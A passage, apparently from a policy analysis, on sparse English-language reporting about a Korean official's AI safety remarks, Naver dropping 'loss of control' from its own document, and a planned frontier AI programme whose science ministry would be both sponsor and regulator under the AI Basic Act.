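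English-language coverage makes the record even thinner. The Korea Times' short report of Bae's September post includes his refusal to slow down and a general remark about safety, but not his list of problems or his call for working brakes. The Asia Business Daily's translated article on his 2024 speech misspells his name three different ways, so a search for "Bae Kyung-hoon" would miss it. Poor coverage can make an executive look more single-minded than he is, but it can't explain why Naver removed loss of control from a document it wrote itself.

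### A sponsor that is also the regulator

The government's next programme will further test these explanations. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) on frontier AI from March 2027. Bae told parliament that Korea needed the extra programme to solve problems facing humanity and respond to cybersecurity threats. Experts quoted in the article doubt that the two programmes can keep separate roles, and one asked the government to state its goals clearly.

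At the rent the ministry pays now, a tenth of that budget would buy about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, enough to train one model past the AI Basic Act's threshold. Its developer could no longer say that its systems were too weak to matter. If the model also met the minister's criteria, the developer would have to send its risk assessment to the science ministry, which would be funding the model.
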